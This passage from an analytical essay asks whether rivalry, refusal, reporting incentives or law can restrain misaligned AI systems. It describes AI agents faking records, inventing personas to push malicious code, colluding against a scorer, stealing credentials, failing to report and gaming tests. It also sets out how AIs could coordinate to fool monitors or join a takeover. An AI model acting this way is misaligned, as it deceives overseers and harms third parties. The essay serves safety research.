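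Two of Carlsmith's proposals address concentrated lapses. Developers could increase a system's capability only while it has no opportunity to go rogue, then test it at length before giving it more freedom. In a talk about the essay, he compares this to getting to know a person well before giving them a high-stakes job, and not giving them an intelligence-enhancing drug on their first day. Developers could also check a random sample of a system's work. If the system cannot tell which tasks people will check, it cannot save its lapses for the unchecked ones.

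Random checks would probably work well for routine jobs, where one task looks much like another. They would work less well in an open conflict between AI systems, because a defending system could see that the situation was unusual and that its overseers were in trouble. In the same talk, a questioner asked whether a very fast rise in capability would weaken the case. Carlsmith agreed that it would be scarier, because people would be working with a much different entity from the one they had tested. His reply still shows that strange motives in AI systems don't entail a takeover. Whether the systems would still behave well on dangerous inputs is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on how much those inputs differ from the safe ones.

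### Lapses under test in 2026

Two pieces of work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, bear on which pattern current systems follow. In the more systematic one, *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 simulated workplaces. Each gave a model an opportunity to do something people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. They varied 12 features of the scenes independently and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

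Six of the features were strategic, meaning they should matter to a system calculating its advantage. These included a threat to replace the system, a human review of its actions, and whether the forbidden act would achieve anything. The other six included the date in the scenario and the amount of irrelevant text. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the lapses four times, using only the strategic features, only the other six, all twelve, and none. Strategic features accounted for slightly more than half of what the model could explain, and for most systems the share was between 30% and 70%.

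Whether the act would work and whether anyone would check had only small effects on how often models misbehaved, and neither pushed behaviour consistently in the expected direction. Both effects should have been much larger if lapses were concentrated where they could succeed. The large effects came from giving the model a goal, setting its goal against the humans' goal, telling it not to misbehave, and telling it how independently to act. Järviniemi and colleagues read the small effect of whether the act would work as some evidence that these models aren't strongly driven by consequences when they misbehave.

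This is only mild evidence for scattered lapses. The cues about whether an act would succeed were subtler than those about conflicting goals, so some models may have missed them. The most recent Claude models in the study often remarked that they might be in a test. The first versions of the workplaces typically produced no lapses, and the researchers had to adjust them until some appeared. None of the scenes offered anything like a takeover, and the newest models in the study, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, were older than the ones that caused trouble that summer.

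AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how that trouble arose during a routine cybersecurity evaluation. AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having AI agents attempt a challenge on each, in 122 runs across seven models. To measure what the models could do, it had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems, and it stopped every run within an hour. Investigators then found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from nine runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

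| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI considered this the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person by an agent that had not been specifically told to deceive.

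The agents don't seem to have been seeking power. AISI concluded that they did these things to complete the task it had set. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told them to leave real people alone, because until then it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", and Barak uses the same image for systems that obey the letter of a specification but violate its spirit. According to a passage from AISI's technical report quoted by Willison (2026), it is also uncertain how far the agent in the worst case recognised that its targets were real.

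The lapses therefore fit neither pattern neatly. They resemble scattered lapses because most runs stayed within bounds, the agents left plenty of traces, and people caught the worst attempt. But they were concentrated in one model and one kind of situation, a hard task with an available way around it. Ordinary use would hardly have revealed them, since the public versions of these models keep their filters, and AISI found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

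Bengio's worry about defenders under pressure applies here, because a system fighting a rogue AI would have a hard task and would probably need internet access and some freedom from cyber filters. The 21% figure for Mythos 5 does not estimate how often such a defender would lapse, because it comes from 43 runs on two challenges, some of them with faulty instructions.

Like AISI, a second independent tester reported new cases in early August, and attempts by Anthropic and OpenAI models to compromise outside systems in July sometimes succeeded, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI credits human vigilance with stopping the agent in several of its runs, and it doubts that any technical barrier in place would reliably have stopped a more capable one.

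The investigation found evidence that weakens calculations based on scattered lapses, which assume that each unit misbehaves independently. An agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts and materials it had set up. Later agents found and used them.

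## Refusing to join a takeover as a weaker requirement

The agents in AISI's evaluation accepted another agent's offer of help without any persuasion. A proponent of the balance-of-power argument could still reply that AI systems don't need to be loyal to anyone, as long as they refuse to help a rogue AI take over. This is a weaker requirement than loose loyalty, since a system could meet it while usually serving its owner badly. A rogue AI that finds no helpers stays small and is much easier to oppose.

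People use "refusing to help" for several kinds of behaviour, though, and some of them achieve far more than others.

### Not joining, not concealing, reporting and resisting

| Behaviour | What it secures | What it demands of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Not joining | The rogue AI gains no capacity from this system | Recognising the plot, and holding out against persuasion, forged orders and good offers |
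| Not concealing | Investigators find honest records and get honest answers | Telling the truth about other AIs, and doing any monitoring work properly |
| Reporting | Every approach the rogue makes could expose it | Acting unasked, having someone to tell, and usually being right |
| Resisting | The rogue loses capacity | Skill, access and permission to act against another system |

Refusing to join a takeover is harder than it sounds, because a rogue AI has no reason to reveal its plan. It might make routine requests, asking an accounting system to approve a payment for extra servers, a scheduling system to move a maintenance visit, and a coding system to approve a small change. A system that would never knowingly help a takeover could still help one by accident. Refusing therefore takes some skill at detecting plots, which is difficult when the rogue AI controls how each request appears.

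The request may also seem to come from the system's own principal. Loyalty then makes refusal less likely, because a system that obeys promptly is the most vulnerable to a forged order. A neutral AI that stands aside because its present arrangements suit it may not do so if offered better ones. The rogue can also repeat the request in different words. If a system refuses 99% of requests and its answers are independent, it has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of a hundred.

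A system can refuse to join a takeover and still cover for the plotters by deleting a log or answering questions vaguely. If it conceals nothing, investigators can at least reconstruct events, but only if somebody thinks to investigate. This limit matters most for systems that monitor other systems, because a lazy monitor can miss a plot without hiding anything on purpose. Carlsmith generally worries less about an AI that merely fails to do its best than about one that goes rogue, but he notes that such a failure can be serious in work that safety depends on, such as monitoring.

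Reporting requires a system to take initiative, know whom to tell, and be right often enough that people keep listening. Resisting requires all of this as well as power over other systems, so it brings back most of the demands that the weaker standard was meant to avoid.

### Which takeovers need recruits

Refusing to join a takeover can stop it only if it needs helpers. Carlsmith uses the term "global vulnerability conditions" for situations in which humanity keeps its power only through some combination of AIs choosing not to seek it and people succeeding in restricting what AIs can do. He thinks the default path to superintelligent agents leads into such a condition. If humanity relies on AI systems to turn down a rogue's offers, it is already in such a condition and depends on those systems' motives.

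Carlsmith then asks how many AIs would have to misbehave, and whether they would have to cooperate. In the extreme case, one AI can disempower humanity by itself. If the ten hostile units in the 1,000-unit world can do decisive harm without help, the other 990 cannot prevent it by refusing to join.

Refusing to join a takeover also doesn't help in the case Carlsmith fears where each AI separately stops taking instructions. None of them has helped another, so each has technically met the requirement not to join a takeover.

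Refusal helps when a takeover requires several AIs to act together. Suppose company A's model cannot take over without company B's, and B trained its model by notably different methods. Carlsmith points out that B's model is then more likely to remain aligned even if A's wants to go rogue. Under the weaker standard, B's model only has to refuse to join, whether or not it is aligned.

Copies of one model are the most likely conspirators because they probably want the same things. Carlsmith adds that this isn't guaranteed, since each copy might want power for itself, as clones of a psychopathic egoist would. Such copies would have to strike a deal before they could act together, so they might be hard to recruit into a takeover even if they had no moral objection to it.

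Carlsmith notes that AIs can also coordinate without exchanging messages, by anticipating one another's behaviour. A monitor might approve a suspicious action because it expects the other system to do the same for it later. No one has approached the monitor, so it has no offer to refuse or report.

### The arithmetic of recruitment

If a rogue AI asks a million copies of a model for help and 99% refuse, it still gains 10,000 helpers. In the 1,000-unit world, a 1% acceptance rate roughly doubles the hostile side from ten units to twenty, and so doubles the number of defenders needed.

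Refusal alone also lets the rogue keep asking other copies. But if each copy it approaches has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that the plot is still secret after n approaches is 0.99<sup>n</sup>, which is about one half after 69 approaches and about 0.7% after 500.

Suppose each copy accepts with probability a, reports with probability r, and otherwise does nothing. A rogue that approaches copies one at a time then gains a/r helpers on average before the first report. If both rates are 1%, it gains one helper. To average 10,000 helpers at the same acceptance rate, it would need a reporting rate of about one in a million. If no copy reported, the rogue could ask all million copies and would gain 1,000 helpers even if 99.9% refused.

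So a small tendency to report can matter more than highly reliable refusal. But the calculation optimistically assumes that somebody reads the first report, believes it and can act before the rogue does. It also assumes that the rogue can't pick out the copies least likely to report, and that copies respond independently, when in practice they may all respond alike.

### Refusal that depends on the odds

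The arithmetic also assumes that a system's willingness to join a plot is fixed, but a system with goals of its own would consider whether the plot was likely to work.

In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a world in which AI systems already run factories and data centres, write most code and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. He accepts the balance-of-power argument for isolated failures in that world, because if one system misbehaves, plenty of others will oppose it, flag the problem or help people correct it. But as in Karnofsky's scenario, systems with bad goals would behave well while a takeover was impossible. Once the systems could win by acting jointly, joining would be a reasonable strategy for each of them if and only if the others would join too.

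Christiano compares an AI takeover to a revolt or a coup, which has two equilibria, or self-sustaining states. In one, every system leaves people in charge because it expects the others to crush it if it rebels. In the other, every system rebels without fearing the others, because it knows they are rebelling too. The systems can have the same goals in both.

Carlsmith's account of an AI's incentives can be used to put rough numbers on the choice to join a takeover. He considers how satisfied the system is without going rogue, how much it wants what a successful takeover would bring, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, and how much it fears failure. Suppose a system values its present situation at 50, its share of a successful takeover at 100, and a failed attempt at 0. Its dislike of the necessary lying and stealing subtracts 20 whether the attempt succeeds or fails.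 If it stays loyal and the rogue wins anyway, it gets 0. Let p be the chance that the takeover succeeds, whether or not the system joins. Joining is then worth 100p − 20 and staying loyal is worth 50(1 − p), so the system joins when p is above about 47%. It would refuse an offer to join at 30% and accept the same offer at 60%.

Expectations of revolt can therefore be self-fulfilling. Suppose that in the 1,000-unit world, 30 units will join once they see ten rebels, another 100 once they see 40, and the rest once they see 140. Ten hostile units are then enough to bring all 1,000 into revolt. If those first 30 units refuse whatever the odds, the count stays at ten and no other unit joins, so a few firm refusals in the right place can stop the revolt from spreading. But a rogue that could fake the appearance of 40 rebels would still set off the next 100, so resisting impersonation matters here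 too.

Christiano says other things could also push the systems from the first equilibrium to the second. A war might make it harder for people to notice and fix problems, and the systems might tell one another that it was time to defect. He also thinks the peaceful equilibrium becomes less stable as joint takeover gets easier, because fewer defectors are enough to show the rest that a takeover is coming. He presents all this as speculative, and considers these outcomes plausible ("tens of percent") but not very likely.

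An audience member asked whether such a takeover might start in a single country, which would warn everyone else. Christiano said that depends on what the systems want, and that small local failures could be excellent evidence. He worries about what happens when developers then train their systems not to repeat the failure. The systems might learn to behave, or they might learn that a half-hearted attempt is a mistake and that any future attempt has to be bigger. A system that learned the second lesson could refuse every small plot and still join a larger one.

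How well the weaker standard answers the circularity charge therefore depends on why the systems refuse. If they refuse because they expect to lose, nobody has to solve alignment first, but the refusals last only as long as people look likely to win. A strong enough aversion to the acts themselves would hold at any odds. In the example, a system whose dislike of the path was worth more than 100 would never join. Instilling that aversion and checking that it survives pressure is a narrower task than full alignment, but it is still an alignment task.

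### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of AI agents recruiting one another on a large scale is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing it. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 agent transcripts and the secret message board.

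OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found one another. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not using such a check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

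About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack. Many of the other 500 seem to have been active at other times, so they can't all be counted as refusals. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that were on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of these joined, though some may have done so only briefly. On 11 July, participation rose rapidly from about 20% after one agent showed that the attack could reach Hugging Face's private files. This resembles Christiano's cascade, in which visible success brings in more participants, although these agents were trying to pass a test and had no plan to overthrow anyone.

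Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that judged the activity malicious and took no part. Another kept using stolen credentials but refrained from deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed another agent's proposal to email a dataset's owner for access because it considered this social engineering, and the other agent dropped the idea.

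Analysis software searched all the transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human to what the others were doing. It found between three and six real cases, and none of those agents alerted a human. Some considered reporting to be outside their task. Others saw no easy way to reach a person and didn't try to find a way. A few treated the message board as the authority, including one that saw a private key in some logs and asked the board for urgent containment.

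The evidence on concealment was more mixed. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained small faked entries in the record of what the agent had done. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer, not people. Agents often tried to get around automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly reasoned about escaping human notice. Wijk and colleagues warn that their searches could have missed stronger cases.

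Nearly all the agents who were present joined, some falsified their records, and none reported. If the 1,200 agents had been independent, zero reports would put the reporting rate below about 0.25% with 95% confidence. With an acceptance rate of 90%, a recruiter could then expect at least 360 helpers before the first report. The agents weren't independent, so this figure is only rough, but it is far more than one helper.

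#### Pressure and false identities

Some agents also sought out others that had little computing budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin their chance of passing. One agent promised to take part, then asked for a two-hour delay. Another told it that its score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds of others, and asked it to honour its commitment. It seems to have given in, and it cited fairness and the value to the group. A system guarding something important would have a serious weakness if it could be persuaded in the same way.

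Another problem was that anybody could post on the board under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action. Within a few hours, agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, and 19 had published keys by the end of the day. At least one agent then acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The episode suggests that agents can notice impersonation and invent a sensible defence, but will sometimes fail to use it.

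#### What people did with the warnings

OpenAI received warnings from security tools, but not from the agents. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on 27 June, during an earlier run of the same test. Responders traced it to agents using a software package service as a message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July the agents' traffic brought the service down. OpenAI took it offline, removed some of the agents' access and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand that the agents were communicating with one another.

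Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI connected its own tests with the attack only on 20 July, after another automated alert. If an agent had reported the plot in June, it would have told OpenAI's responders something they already partly knew. Reports are useful only if the people who receive them recognise how serious the misconduct is, and a strange new kind is easy to underrate.

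#### How much this says about a takeover

There are good reasons to be cautious about drawing conclusions from this. Around 95% of the attackers were copies of a single research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration with other agents, and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards. OpenAI says it usually intends its agents to work in isolation, but lets them delegate work to other agents in some fraction of samples. An agent with that training might mistake a request on the board for a legitimate instruction. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in information about the scorer, 25 were following another agent's assignment, and 21 wanted to help their peers (an agent could have more than one motive).

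Seizing power from humanity would be a far more obvious wrong than cheating on a test, and agents that went along with this attack might balk at a takeover. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The attack is stronger evidence about the early stages of a plot, which could look much like it. Each agent had a mundane reason to join, and none had to want anything terrible. One of the investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last.

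The investigation also produced some evidence about how well models report on one another when people ask them to. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind some of the attackers, did most of the reading. It found much wrongdoing by other agents, including copies of itself. However, it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no case in which it lied to them, but they doubt they would have noticed one. Even so, it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis when asked, although its copies had alerted nobody during the attack.

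### Paying AI systems to report

If few systems report voluntarily, people could offer incentives to report. Competition authorities already do this by offering leniency to the first company in a cartel to confess. The offer works partly by making the members distrust one another, and a rogue AI that could not tell which of its contacts would report it might approach fewer of them. In the recruitment example, raising the reporting rate from 1% to 5% would cut the expected number of helpers the rogue gains before the first report from one to 0.2.

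A reward could be extra computing time, money that the system may direct to a purpose it cares about, or a promise to preserve its parameters. It could also be recognition. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* asked for the name of the agent that had refused to take part, to set a precedent of honouring such agents. Recognition would take almost no effort to grant, though nobody knows whether it would influence any later system.

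The reward changes a self-interested system's calculation. Take the system that values its present situation at 50 and joins when the takeover's chance of success passes 47%. If reporting earns it an extra 30, which it collects only if people stay in charge, the threshold rises to about 56%. An extra 300 instead would raise it to about 82%. No finite reward raises it to 100%, because a promise from people who are about to lose power is worth very little. Rewards would therefore do the most good early, while the plot still looks likely to fail, and the least in the middle of a cascade.

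The system also has to believe the offer. Developers regularly test models in invented situations, so a model has reason to suspect that both the plot and the reward are made up. A developer that wanted models to believe its promises would have to keep them even when that was inconvenient, and publicly enough for later models to learn about it.

False reports are the other difficulty. Suppose the reward tempts one copy in 10,000 to invent a plot. Among a million copies, that produces 100 false reports, while a real plotter who approaches 500 copies, each with a 1% chance of reporting, would prompt about five true ones. Investigators could look for several reports that name the same culprit, but copies of one model might invent similar stories. A system might even start a plot to collect the reward for exposing it. Paying only for reports that investigators can confirm would remove much of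 the temptation, but it would also discourage a system that has good grounds for suspicion and no proof.

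## Whether law and rivalry can restrain AI systems that are not aligned

A reward for reporting treats an AI system as a party to a bargain instead of a servant, and some people would extend this idea much further. In their view, AI systems don't have to be loyal, or even reluctant to help a takeover, as long as there are many of them, they want different things, and they do better by trading than by fighting. Each system would then want laws that protect it from the others, and the same laws could protect people. This would fully answer the circularity charge, because it doesn't require solving any part of alignment.

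### Hanson's immigrants and retirees

The economist Robin Hanson made this case early. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he asks readers to imagine that they have to leave their country and choose another. Most would want a place where people needed their skills, goods were cheap and theft was rare, and few would choose by studying how the inhabitants answer surveys about values.

Hanson thinks people should judge future robots in the same way. Until robots are vastly more capable than humans, people should want capable, law-abiding ones to trade with. Once they are, people will be more like retirees choosing a country, with few skills to offer and a strong interest in neighbours who respect property. If the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with people, Hanson expects humanity's "retirement income" to buy a comfortable place in whatever strange world the robots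 make. A robot that wanted to cancel human property rights would then have to weaken the law that protects its own property.

One reader of the post in effect raised the circularity charge, asking why engineers who can build robots that value obeying the law would not give them other good values too. This objection is fair if somebody has to install respect for the law, because that is a kind of alignment, to a legal code instead of a principal's wishes. But robots might also obey the law because it benefits them, as many people do. In that case nobody has to install anything, but the robots obey only as long as it benefits them.

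Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI and economics, defends this self-interested version. He expects AIs with goals of their own to get most of what they want by working, trading and owning property, as people with conflicting interests do. He favours bringing AIs into the legal system because an AI with no lawful way to pursue its goals has more reason to deceive its owners or rebel. He also expects capability to be spread over many systems, each only a little better than the last, so that none could easily take over.

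### The game with and without contracts

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, turns the idea into a formal game. Goldstein also co-wrote the model of a race to disable rival AIs. Salib and Goldstein assume that the AIs are misaligned and have "moderate power", meaning they could do people terrible harm but could not count on an easy victory.

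Each side either attacks the other or ignores it. People attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely, and the AI attacks by permanently disempowering people. In each cell, the AI's payoff comes first.

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking them and 3,000 by leaving them alone. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same holds for people, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each instead of 3,000.

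Criminal penalties would not deter a misaligned AI from fighting people, because it already expects them to shut it down and they have nothing worse to threaten. A legal right not to be switched off would not help much either, since people would gain by violating it and the AI knows that. The two sides could sign a contract not to fight, but if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

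Salib and Goldstein propose that the law should instead let AIs make small, ordinary contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time to use as it likes. If either side breaks the contract, a court can order it to pay, and nobody's survival is at stake. The AI would also need the right to own property, so it can keep what it earns, and the right to sue people who harm it. Corporations already have all these rights.

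In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and the exchanges continue until one side attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack. If both sides expect trade to last that long, neither gains by striking first.

But mutual attack is still an equilibrium, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. If the total value of future trade is V, a side does better to trade than to attack when its confidence that the other will trade is above 1,000/(V − 4,000). At 1,667 exchanges, this threshold is 99.9%, which two parties who half expect to be destroyed have no hope of reaching. At 2,000 exchanges it is 50%, and at 10,000 it is about 4%. Trade therefore makes peace much more stable only if both sides expect it to last a long time.

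The model also leaves out any discount on the future. Salib and Goldstein say that adding one would generally mean that peace needed more exchanges, but with a large enough discount, no number of exchanges would be enough. Suppose that after each exchange there is a 0.1% chance that trade ends for good. The expected value of all future trade is then 3,000, short of the 5,000 needed to beat a surprise attack. Trade is worth more than an attack only if that chance is below about 0.06%.

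### How long people stay worth trading with

Trade might end because the AIs no longer need anything from people. Salib and Goldstein answer with the economic idea of comparative advantage. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of billable time, so she pays a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that only wants to discover prime numbers might be better than people at maintaining its servers and still pay them to do it, because its computing time is worth more when spent on primes.

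The argument that misaligned AIs would gain from trading with people depends on which resource is scarce. People don't need specialised chips to live, so an AI that is short of chips can hire them and pay in things it has plenty of. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let people die. Robots are a further problem, because if the AI can build one that maintains servers for less than a human's cost of living, no wage will both suit the AI and keep the human alive.

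They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities with a history of commerce between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These effects are real, but they come from humans with similar abilities, where neither group could cheaply replace the other.

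In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, one of the two authors conceded that there are no guarantees, and that conditions could change so that people and AIs no longer had any mutually beneficial trades to make. To delay this, Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs some rights that people have, including the rights to improve themselves, to reproduce freely and to keep their activities private. The law could also require AIs to log how they use computing power and to cooperate with monitoring. Fines would start to deter AIs that own property, because those AIs would have something to lose.

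### Twenty superintelligences and humanity

Richard Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* traces a long-running debate about AI between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's shortest answer to the hope that law can restrain AI is point 34 of "AGI Ruin", his list of reasons for pessimism. He argues that people cannot take part in agreements between superintelligences, partly because they cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. If there are 20 superintelligences with different goals, he expects that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

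Yudkowsky grants much of what Hanson wants to show. In point 34, superintelligences with different goals find conflict wasteful and reach a settlement, but the settlement excludes people.

Yudkowsky next explains how the settlement could work. Suppose an AI that secretly wants to make staples designs tiny machines, and people ask another AI, which secretly wants to make paperclips, to check the designs. The designer doesn't know what the checker wants, but it can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it has a reason to approve a dangerous design. Yudkowsky says human-level intelligences couldn't do this. He also gives a version without the exotic reasoning, in which the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside the design, and the checker can see that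 the new system will divide the universe between them.

A hidden superintelligence that two AIs built together to pursue both their goals would work like a self-enforcing treaty. If each AI had an even chance of winning a war that destroyed a fifth of everything, each could expect to get 40% of the original total by fighting. Building the superintelligence together would give each of them 50%.

There are serious doubts about these mechanisms. A modern AI system's "code" is mostly billions of learned numbers, and Yudkowsky stresses in the same list how little people can read from them. One AI would have to work out another's intentions from these numbers and confirm that the system it inspected was the one actually running. Much more capable systems might manage this, but AIs could be powerful for a long time before they can verify one another's promises. Building a joint successor is also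 an alignment problem, because the two AIs would have to make a new superintelligence that reliably served their combined goals. If that problem is as hard as Yudkowsky believes, early AIs may not trust themselves to solve it.

Even if the AIs can make such a treaty, they may not gain much by leaving people out. If 21 equal parties share everything, each gets about 4.8%. If the 20 AIs exclude humanity, each gets 5%, minus its share of the losses from doing so, so exclusion benefits them only if it destroys less than about 4.8% of the total. But if people own half of everything, as they might in the early years of Hanson's retirement, each AI holds 2.5% and could double its share. Exclusion then benefits the AIs unless it destroys at least half the total. People are therefore a more tempting target when they own more, and they are safe only if they can still inflict large losses on an attacker.

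### Cooperation among today's agents

AI systems can cooperate at other people's expense without reading each other's code or exchanging messages. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent could see past prices and its own results. The researchers told the agents to seek long-run profit and never mentioned collusion. Prices still settled above the competitive level, partly because the agents avoided moves that might start a price war. Seemingly harmless changes to the instructions affected how far above that level prices settled.

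This peace between the firms came at the customers' expense, so it is a small-scale example of point 34. The experiment also shows that repeated dealing can support cooperation without a court, which is encouraging for the agents' side of Salib and Goldstein's game. But the agents came from the same model family and played a simple game for small stakes, so the experiment is weak evidence about how systems with very different goals would divide up a world.

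The Hugging Face attack was a larger case of cooperation outside any law, but most of the agents were copies of one model, so it wasn't a pact among rivals either. The signatures they adopted could also prove only who sent a message, not whether the sender would keep its word, which the AIs in Yudkowsky's example have to know.

### The colonial analogy

Both sides of the debate appeal to the history of European empires. Pessimists compare the European powers to the twenty superintelligences. The powers often fought one another, but at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 they agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, with no African ruler taking part. In 1900, eight powers sent troops to China to suppress the Boxer rising, though two of them, Russia and Japan, were at war with each other less than four years later. The invaders' rivalry and their own laws of war and treaty usually failed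 to protect local people.

Optimists can point to Siam, which kept its independence partly because Britain and France both wanted a buffer between their colonies. In 1896 the two empires agreed to leave its central region alone. Siam still lost a good deal of land to both, but its people would hardly have done better facing one empire with no rival.

China's relations with Britain suggest that trade does not remove the temptation to use force once one side can win easily. In the eighteenth century, British merchants traded at Canton under the Chinese government's rules, and the trade was very profitable. Britain went to war over those rules in 1839, after generations of trade, when its navy could win with little difficulty.

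Salib and Goldstein mention similar episodes within countries. Edward I expelled the Jews from England when his loans came due, and Portuguese inquisitors extorted money from wealthy Jewish merchants by threatening them with trial. Salib and Goldstein use these examples to show why traders need legal protection, but the examples also show that a stronger party can withdraw that protection when it becomes expensive to honour.

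The analogy may understate the danger from AIs in one way and overstate it in another. Empires usually needed local people as workers, taxpayers and allies, and advanced AIs might not. But AIs will start out inside human institutions, on machines that people own, rather than arriving from overseas with their own armies. People will therefore have some time to shape the terms of the relationship, though how much depends on how quickly the AIs become stronger.

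### Promises that a stronger party can break

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the political scientist James Fearon's bargaining model of war to this problem. In the model, two sides dispute some resources. If war would destroy 20% of the resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40% from fighting. Both sides would do better with any split that gives each more than 40%, so a war needs some special explanation.

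One explanation is that the sides disagree about their odds of winning. If each believes it has a 65% chance, each expects to get 52% of what is at stake from war, and no split can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks this disagreement is unusually likely between people and AIs, because AI abilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war before. Both sides would also have reasons to bluff.

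Changes in power can cause war even when the sides agree about the odds. Suppose people and an AI are dividing a pot of resources that refills every year for ten years, and whoever wins a war keeps 80% of everything that remains. The AI has a 20% chance of winning this year and will have a 70% chance in every later year. If people attack now, they can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 10, or 6.4 years' worth of resources. If they wait, the AI can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 9, or about 5 years' worth, by fighting next year, so it won't settle for less. People would then get at most about 4 of the remaining nine years' worth, or about 5 in total even if the AI gives them everything in the first year, so they would rather attack now.

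Fighting now is wasteful, because both sides would prefer a deal that gave people 7 years' worth and the AI 3. Fighting is worth only 1.6 to the AI. But the AI will want to renegotiate once it is stronger, and it cannot bind its future self now. It may also foresee an attack by people and strike first.

Goldstein notes that when power shifts gradually, rational parties may be able to adjust their bargain as they go. Sudden shifts are more dangerous, and he gives reasons to expect them from AI, such as AIs that improve themselves and abilities that appear abruptly as models grow. Having many AIs helps only if none can jump ahead, or if the others can offset one that does.

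Some bargains are unstable because they change the balance of power. Israel's dispute over the Golan Heights in 1967 was hard to settle because whoever held the high ground would have a military advantage afterwards. Goldstein thinks an agreement to let people switch AIs off would be similar, since accepting it would immediately weaken the AIs. An agreement about self-improvement has the same problem, and he sees no obvious compromise. This is awkward for his proposal with Salib, which relies on the law to stop AIs from improving themselves without oversight. The profits of trade may persuade some AIs to accept such a rule, but an AI that expected to become strong enough to do without trade would have the most to gain by breaking it.

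His remedies include better measurement of AI abilities, a cap on their growth and a place for AIs in democratic politics. A cap would address the problem most directly, but someone would have to enforce it on every developer, and a world that could do that would have much less need for rival AIs to keep it safe.

### Who would enforce the law

The argument that law and rivalry can restrain misaligned AIs is not circular, at least in the version where AIs obey because obeying benefits them. Its premises concern costs, profits and the number of competitors, and a critic who believes that nobody will ever align a powerful AI could consistently accept all of them.

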